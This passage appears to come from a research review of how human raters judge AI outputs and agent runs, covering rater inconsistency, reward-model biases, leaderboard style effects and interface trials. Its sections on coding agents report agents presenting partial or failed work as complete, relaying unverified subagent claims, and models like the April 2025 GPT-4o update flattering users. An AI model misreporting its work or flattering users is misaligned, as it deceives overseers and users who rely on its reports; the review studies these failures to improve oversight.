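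People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the stronger preference for caution. The researchers call this a small effect. Neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video.

The groups compared the same kinds of clips, so the behaviour in the clips does not explain the difference. After watching the crash, participants also wrote less favourable comments about the car's abilities, which fits the proposed explanation. But a crash might make people value caution whatever they think of this car, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

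Dandekar and colleagues also argue that raters should hold whichever beliefs lead to the best agent that training can produce from the available comparisons. Raters should therefore assume perfect behaviour when an agent has unlimited data and no physical or software limits, but they should usually take a robot's unreliable steering into account. The paper proves that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the loss could be up to 100 times the mistake. The proof assumes error-free choices between single steps, so it gives a worst case for a simple setting.

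In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with a goal and two cliff squares while some of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, the agent earned an average return of −7.4 with ratings from a simulated rater who knew this and −8.5 with ratings from one who assumed it had perfect control. The second rater had taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. When only 10% of moves were random, the rater who assumed perfect control got better results than the one who knew the true rate (3.1 compared with 1.5). The simulation supports telling raters about an agent's serious limitations more than it supports making their beliefs exactly accurate.

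The researchers suggest briefing raters on an agent's known weaknesses and showing them its latest behaviour at intervals during training. A good impression can also make raters check less. One regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job.

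### Checking agents that use a computer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent displays its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

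In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart in the browser contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate.

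In the second study, people judged finished runs with the help of different summaries. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognized only 39% of wrong answers as wrong when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when it was a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in task difficulty. Still, the flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

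In the third study, people had about five minutes per task and could search the web. The published averages imply that with the ordinary display they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers (46%) and rejected 2 of 24 correct ones. They accepted the same number of wrong answers with a redesigned display. Participants often checked parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

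These samples are small, and the researchers chose tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot, so the rates do not apply to agents in general. The people also judged each run on its own, whereas a rater who compares two runs could overlook the same error in both and still pick the better one.

Following an agent can also narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised agents on web pages with manipulative designs concentrated on the agent's path and were less aware of the rest of the page. Even so, in 14 of the 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent.

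### Gaze recordings and defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which 36 people wore gaze-tracking glasses while they worked with a coding agent. Each person had six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In two others, it failed a visible check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed every check. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

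Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants left the silent defect in place in 43 of 71 tasks (61%). In 34 of these 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants had the requirements and the code throughout and could run the code on their own examples, so the failures were mostly errors in how they reconstructed what the code did. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it.

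Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. The share resolved varied even more with the particular defect, from 8% to 75% across tasks.

The gaze recordings did not reliably show who would catch a defect. Across all participants, eyes paused 147 times a minute in successful tasks and 167 times in unsuccessful ones, but this difference was reversed among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other. Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved a defect and 43% when they missed it, possibly because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer when they resolved a defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although they may have spent some of the extra time on repairs.

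Experiencing failure changed how well people checked. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The last figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that suspicion can fade quickly, whereas it is constant in the model of the hidden installation error.

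According to the review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) describes earlier research, using eye tracking and brain imaging, in which people reviewed code differently depending on whether they thought a man, a woman or a machine had written it.

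### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Relying on an agent's final message does harm mainly when the message misdescribes the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in such messages and finds that 69.3% of the false claims overstate success. The largest group, 110 claims, presents partial work as complete. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes (structures that speed up searches). Two tests passed and the agent reported all tasks complete, but for some tables its code stopped before creating the indexes. The 69.3% is a share of the false claims, so it does not show how often agents make them.

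*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent acted against the developer's wishes. It also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", so an agent's summary can repeat what a subagent told it.

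*AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agents had received. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. One model, Qwen3.6, said a research agent was complete and all its citations worked, one round after an automatic judge had reported no matching citations. Because admissions of failure were more reliable than claims of success, a rater could check the claims of success first.

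A rater could often find the problem in a full log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A rater who reads only the final message never sees this evidence. Even careful readers of the log may blame the wrong step, because they often pick a step that comes after the false belief entered the agent's plan. Feedback on individual steps would then penalise a consequence of the mistake rather than its cause.

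If raters believe these summaries, training rewards an agent for claiming success as well as for achieving it, much as it rewarded hiding the failed installation.

### Where a test can replace the rater

Many tasks can be checked without relying on a rater's picture of what happened. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes benchmarks that check the final web address, a database record or the contents of a file. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes artificial websites built to train a computer-use agent. The developers compare each site's database before and after a task, and an AI model judges whether the agent made the intended change and no others. A false summary from the agent cannot alter the database comparison. When such a test covers everything that matters, the weaknesses of human raters have little effect on training.

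Human verdicts can also be consistent when people have the right materials. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students in AI judged computer-use runs using the instructions, the scoring rules, every action and the screenshots. Pairs of annotators agreed in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent, on whether the agent had completed the task. Kappa scores, which correct for agreement by chance, were 0.77 to 0.88. Agreement was far higher than among readers of chatbot responses in PreferRead, probably because the question was more precise and the annotators had explicit rules.

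Annotators who agree can still be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert re-examined 30 high-quality runs that another benchmark's human annotators had accepted as successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a picture that was a phone screenshot. The annotators had the picture, so they had apparently missed a detail or read the instruction loosely.

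Tests also miss problems. The available checks caught neither the silent defects in the coding experiment nor the missing database indexes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. For example, code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Developers can add more tests, but only for requirements someone has thought of.

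Outcomes on live websites are also hard to check directly, because an outside developer usually cannot inspect the sites' databases. For these sites, Fara-1.5's developers used AI models to score each run against a list of criteria, so the scores depend on a model's reconstruction of what happened instead of a human rater's.

Tests are least useful for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America describes one such task, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, a judgment no program could have made. The value of a new research direction may also take months to become clear. Developers who want to train agents for such work therefore have to depend more on what people think of the record.

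Sometimes the user has not decided what counts as success. The aquarium in the Magentic-UI study charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this and wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. A developer could not have written a test for the right answer without asking them first.

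## What preference datasets and released models show

Most people who rate AI outputs do so to train a product or rank chatbots, not as part of an experiment on raters, but researchers can still analyse their ratings afterwards. These datasets cover far more people and topics than the experiments do. However, nobody planted known errors in the responses or kept everything else equal between them, so the datasets are better at showing what raters favour than why they favour it.

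### When the same person rates the same thing twice

If someone gives the same item two very different ratings, at least one of the ratings does not reflect a settled judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two public datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a user's request is.

In PRISM, some people scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers studied 44 cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart. When a chatbot answered "Hello" with a standard greeting and an offer of help, one annotator scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

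Ghafouri and colleagues class the scores for the greeting as a non-attitude, an answer given by someone who has no opinion but has to respond. The term comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The answer about Kanye West is their example of a constructed preference, since a neutral reply can seem balanced one day and evasive another. They also describe measurement artefacts, which are errors caused by the rating process. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, probably because they had not read it properly the first time.

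Of the 44 cases, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as artefacts, and considered the last one a real but unsettled opinion. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they do not show how often ratings in general lack an opinion behind them. The line between non-attitudes and constructed preferences also depends on the topic. Unstable scores count as a non-attitude for a greeting, which gives people little to have an opinion about, but as a constructed preference for a contested subject.

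Three tests can help to separate these types in new data.

| Test | What stays the same | What a changed rating suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | Everything except the time | Non-attitude |
| Reword the item | The meaning | Constructed preference |
| Swap the order of the responses | The responses | Low-effort answering, such as taking the first acceptable option |

Ghafouri and colleagues used the first test on PRISM and the second on PluriHarms, which has three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. The same person's scores for the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing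 the automatic shutdown.

The paper treats this as a constructed preference. But the annotator may have had a firm view about sabotaging reactors and not realised that the second request described it. That would be a reconstruction error, which the rewording test cannot distinguish from a constructed preference. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the annotator what they thought each request would lead to.

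All three tests also fail to detect when annotators interpret the question consistently but differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can give stable ratings and still disagree.

### Consistent annotators gave stricter ratings

In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to be more lenient, so their inconsistency did not average out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. This helps to explain why removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed nearly a fifth of majority verdicts. The paper's summary also presents the 13 points as the effect of removing those annotators, but its analysis compares the two halves. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by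 about 6.6 points.

This does not show that the stricter annotators were right, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent for that reason alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would improve if developers removed or downweighted inconsistent annotators. Companies would also struggle to screen out such annotators in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The researchers say that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

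### A proposed audit of raters' state

The same person may also rate differently when tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to disturbing material could make raters favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a share *f* of ratings come from people in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a supportive reply by δ, the average preference moves by

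$$f \times \delta$$

If *f* is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a reply that would otherwise win half its comparisons wins 53% of them. A reward model fitted to those choices would give it an advantage of 0.12 units.

Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

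Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the hypothesis, and their numbers are only illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they found little about people who compare chatbot replies. They propose a pilot study that would measure emotional support in the answers that three versions of the open model Tulu 3 give to 200 prompts. The pilot would check whether their measures are reliable, but it could not show that raters' state had caused any difference. GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3. A direct test would need individual raters' histories, including what they had been exposed to, but companies rarely release such data.

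### Length, formatting and tone on public leaderboards

In 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by its users' votes, tried to separate the effect of a reply's style from the quality of the model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here β is the strength of each model, and *z* is the difference in a feature such as length, divided by the two replies' total and then standardized. The coefficient γ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. It is 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much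 of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, applied similar controls to its own leaderboard in 2025 and also adjusted for how long a reply took to load. The company interrupts ordinary conversations to ask users which of two replies they prefer (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). The table shows how some models' ranks moved after each operator applied its style controls.

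| Leaderboard | Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |

On Scale AI's leaderboard, a reply 2,000 tokens longer than the one it was compared with won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to favour replies that loaded more slowly, even after the company adjusted for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

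Tone also predicts votes. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, used an AI model to label the emotional tone of replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Tastes also vary between groups of raters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that votes in general arena data did not favour politer replies, although choices in two other preference datasets did.

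Citations are a useful case because readers can check them. In *Search Arena* (2025), users voted on replies from AI systems that search the web. They rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as citations that supported a claim (0.29). They probably did not open many of the links. The voters in *SciArena* (2025), researchers judging answers about scientific literature, clearly favoured citations that supported the claims. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 in three public arenas. Expertise may explain these differences, but the questions were also different.

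### Why a longer answer wins

A rater may prefer a longer answer because it contains more correct and useful information, in which case the rating follows the outcome. The answer may instead look more thorough than it is, for example because it repeats itself in different words or adds plausible but false details, and then the rating follows a mistaken picture of the answer. Or the rater may have noticed little except that one answer was longer, which is possible given how much text annotators leave unread.

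Votes alone cannot separate these explanations. Suppose that each unit of extra length adds *a* to an answer's real value, *b* to its false appearance of thoroughness and *c* as a simple cue. If nothing else in the data distinguishes these effects, the fitted coefficient for length is

$$\gamma = a + b + c$$

A coefficient of 0.25 is consistent with a benefit from length (*a*) of 0.25 and no error (*c*), or with no benefit and an error of 0.25.

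This makes adjusted rankings hard to interpret. LMSYS points out that an answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step. Adjusting for length then underrates the model. But if *b* and *c* account for most of the coefficient, the unadjusted ranking overrates it. Both rankings are based on the same votes, which do not show whether the adjusted or unadjusted ranking is more accurate.

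The estimate also depends on what else the analysis includes. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena. After controlling for the citations in each answer and for how much it contained that the other did not, they found no statistically significant effect of length. An answer with one standard deviation more unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win. The researchers who compared the answers may therefore have wanted more content rather than more words. But the analysis did not measure whether the unique content was true, so an answer could also gain from invented details. Length had a much larger effect in a second dataset, although that dataset had only 169 comparisons.

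Changing length on purpose is a better way to isolate its effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature, either length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and stayed as similar as possible otherwise. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. On average, they slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the added feature and their choices, but most seem to have liked list formatting.

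This counts against the idea that people choose whatever is longer. However, the rewriting lengthened answers with redundant phrases, and a rater can recognise padding more easily than false detail. To test for false thoroughness, researchers would need to add convincing but false details and see whether people chose the answer more often. *Style Over Substance* (2025) gives some reason to expect that they would, because its evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

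### Biases in current reward models

Reward models can pick up these patterns from the data and amplify them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same collection of preference datasets. In a sample of that collection, when only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Across all five features, the models' choices correlated positively with the added feature (+0.36), while people's choices correlated negatively.

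*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including one that led a public benchmark. The oldest had the familiar bias towards length. It often ranked a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was long, but did no better than chance when both were ordinary length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to prevent a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

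Confident wording still earned higher scores. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. The models also gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to those stated with doubt. Training on these scores rewards a language model for sounding certain whether or not it is right, as one would expect from the experiments on assertive writing.

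Agreement with the user was the hardest bias to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models got right and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

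Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with one of these reward models and subtracted points for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred when they trained it without the penalty.

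Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish a bias that has been eliminated from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The problem may appear only in the new answers that the trained model produces. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than been replaced.

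These results show how the reward models behave, but they are weaker evidence about the people who labeled the data. A model can exaggerate a mild tendency in its raters. It can also acquire a bias they never had, as the length penalty in newer models shows.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

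OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. On May 2, OpenAI gave more detail. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse.

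OpenAI described this as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings mattered. Its accounts support the claim that they contributed to the flattery, but not that they were the only cause.

User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users, and measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences were positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company had no pre-release test specifically for flattery. It released the update because users seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The same kind of judgment had helped train the model, so using it again to approve the release was unlikely to expose mistakes it had introduced in training.

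A user who gets praise for a bad business plan can read the whole reply, but when they rate it they can't see what will happen if they follow the advice. They may believe the praise, so that their thumbs-up reflects a false picture of the plan, or they may know the praise is undeserved and enjoy it anyway. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and would block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

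### Whether preference data reward flattery in general

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's choices generally favour agreement. An AI grader, which matched human judgments on about 92% of test items, scored how far each reply endorsed the user's claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one.

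| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users with their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is appropriate, because a reply should agree with a user who is right. This is good evidence against the explanation that people always reward flattery. A reward model could still learn from many deserved agreements to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong.

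The exception is that Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred replies that agreed with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a mistaken view of who was to blame in a quarrel. These users asked their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, so they may have had a personal stake in the answer. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not vary these separately. They suggest that people may choose differently when a task asks them to think about values than when it only asks which reply they like.

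## Trials of rater interfaces

Besides wording the question, developers of a rater's interface choose how much of the outcome to show, how to lay it out, how long raters may look and whether an AI model comments on it. Several research groups have changed one of these things and measured the effect on ratings.

A new interface helps if it brings ratings closer to the results of an independent check of the outcome. Higher agreement between raters doesn't show this, because raters who are misled in the same way also agree, and neither does a closer match with older ratings, which may contain the same mistakes. Experimenters can get an independent check by planting a bug in a program, using a game with known rewards, or hiring experts to check the facts first. Even then, a system trained on the better ratings may not behave better, and few researchers have tested whether it does.

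### Showing more of the outcome

Raters can't recover evidence missing from the record by reading it carefully, so the interface has to show them more. In the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues studied, showing people the board raised the share of right decisions from roughly 43% to 68%, although it also made them reject more correct moves.

OpenAI used the same kind of remedy when it added white lines to the robot-hand scene, and a second camera would be another. OpenAI did not report how accurate its evaluators were with and without the lines.

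Raters of text often need a source to check a claim against. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested several ways of providing one. They took 1,918 sentences from real answers by the chatbot Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the team treated their majority verdict as the truth. The team also built an AI assistant that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a level of confidence. Ten separate groups of about 72 crowd workers then judged sentences. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output.

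On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, unaided workers were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw the assistant's search results did about as well (68.7%), and those who also saw its chosen quotations reached 73.3%. All the workers could search the web themselves, so the quotations mainly saved them the trouble of finding the evidence.

A gap as large as that between 67.3% and 73.3% would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the team tested nine aids. If none of the aids had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would show a gap this large about 19% of the time. Accuracy with the same aid was similar in a follow-up, at 75.1%, but the follow-up had no unaided group for comparison, and many of its workers may already have had practice.

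More evidence also gives raters more to read. The people who checked the browser agent Magentic-UI had its full log, and the programmers who faced silent defects could run the code, yet both groups missed many errors. Neither experiment included a group without this access, so it may have helped, but it wasn't enough to prevent those misses.

### Helping raters notice what is there

The simplest remedy for filtering is to give people more time. In an experiment by Kamali and colleagues, more time helped people recognise generated pictures. With long texts, a developer also has to persuade people to use the extra time on the parts they would otherwise skip.

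In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make two long answers easier to compare. Their interface uses GPT-4 to split each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. Claims that seem less relevant to the user's question appear in paler grey, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which presents DxHF as a case study, adds that annotators can select a keyword to see every matching claim from both answers. They can also collapse the claims and read the original text.

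In the trial, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Among the 138 people who were not fully certain of some choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. At the participants' pay of £6 for about half an hour, the extra time costs about 6 pence per comparison.

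But "correct" here meant matching the label in HH-RLHF, an existing dataset of human preferences. The trial shows that DxHF brought people closer to earlier raters, who had read the answers in the usual way and may have missed the same faults. The trial also used only ten pairs of answers, chosen to require no specialist knowledge. A stronger version would plant errors in the answers and count how many people caught them with each display.

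DxHF can also introduce errors. GPT-4 sometimes adds or changes a word when it extracts a claim, and a serious mistake could appear in pale grey because the software marked it as irrelevant. Some participants found the extra information distracting. Shi and colleagues say the interface suits factual comparisons better than judgments about tone, style or coherence.

Asking raters about particular faults may help without any new display. It seemed to help the workers studied by Hosking and colleagues, whose overall scores reflected errors better after they had checked for them. Annotators tend to skip the ends of answers, so a developer could also ask a question about the last paragraph before the rating buttons appear. The blurred page used for PreferRead could serve a similar purpose if raters had to uncover the whole text first. However, De Langis and colleagues used it only to record reading,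 so we can only guess whether it would help. Both ideas could backfire, because people might hunt for the answer to the question and skip the middle, or drag the pointer along the lines without reading.

Marking faulty words or regions is better supported, but mainly as a way to collect more detailed labels. The marks and scores in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* helped train a better image generator. That doesn't show whether marking the faults in two images helps people choose between them more accurately. If software supplies the marks, raters may assume unmarked areas are fine.

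### Telling raters what to count

A rater can see everything in a clip and still judge it differently from the model of human judgment built into the training software. Lang and Forré would deal with such mismatches by modelling the rater's beliefs and leaving the display alone. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's judgments fit the model already in the software.

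The researchers used a delivery-van game like the one Knox and colleagues had used to compare partial return (the rewards within a clip) with regret (how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour). Participants first learned what every object in the game was worth, so the researchers knew the true rewards and could check whether an agent trained on the participants' choices would earn them.

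In the first experiment, the screen showed either the partial return or the regret of each clip. Nobody told participants to use the number, but their choices clearly shifted towards agreeing with it. A developer could not normally show this number, because calculating it requires the reward function that the ratings are collected to infer.

The next experiment trained people to work out either regret or partial return themselves, with ten people in each group. Both groups followed their training closely. Regret training produced better agents than no training, while partial return training produced worse ones, even though it made people's choices more consistent with the standard formula that the software assumes. The researchers attribute the worse result to the ambiguity of partial return, which cannot distinguish arriving from wandering forever.

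Training carried over only partly to a different game, which had a spaceship in place of the van. People who had learned partial return still applied it, but regret training no longer had a measurable effect on choices. People trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game had tired them out.

Changing the question takes almost no effort. One group of nine people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording moved choices slightly towards partial return, and the second had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each clip left the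 van. It moved choices towards regret instead, which takes luck out of the judgment. With nine or ten people in each group, these effects are uncertain, but the last one suggests that raters may understand a question differently from its author.

The researchers say that such methods change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. Their experiments can't fully test this, because participants judged by values assigned to them in the game. Someone with real views about a robot or a chatbot might give up a legitimate concern to follow the instructions.

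### Letting raters say they cannot tell

Some interfaces let raters decline to choose, which should help when raters know they lack evidence. Suppose a third of raters can't tell which output is better and guess, while 80% of the rest prefer output A. A then wins 70% of the choices, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts it ahead by 0.85 units. If the raters who guessed declined instead, A would win 80% of the remaining choices and lead by 1.39 units.

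The option does not help when raters are mistaken but feel certain. For example, viewers who confidently reported seeing a kick that was not shown would have had no reason to use it.

Researchers have offered raters a "can't tell" option more often than they have tested its effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed all "can't tell" answers from their data, as Christiano and colleagues had done with pairs that people could not compare. Jain and colleagues included "Can't confidently assess" but asked workers to avoid it and scored it as a wrong answer. None of these teams compared ratings with and without the option.

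If raters decline to answer whenever a log is ambiguous, removing those answers also leaves the reward model with no direct information about ambiguous logs, and an agent that produces many of them may go unpenalized. A developer could send those cases to someone with access to the full outcome, reserving expensive checks for cases where ordinary raters have said they are uncertain.

### Critiques written by AI models

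A developer can also have an AI model point out flaws in the record instead of rearranging it. OpenAI published an early test of this in 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game.

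Saunders and colleagues found that people who could see the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone. That increase alone does not show better judgment, since someone who accepts every complaint will also report more flaws. In a stronger test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaws they had put in, and raters with critiques found those flaws 50% more often. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not put into words, so a rater can't take a critique that mentions no flaws as proof that the answer has none.

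For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors had access to a critic model and tried to insert bugs that it missed at least a third of the time. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people rated highly.

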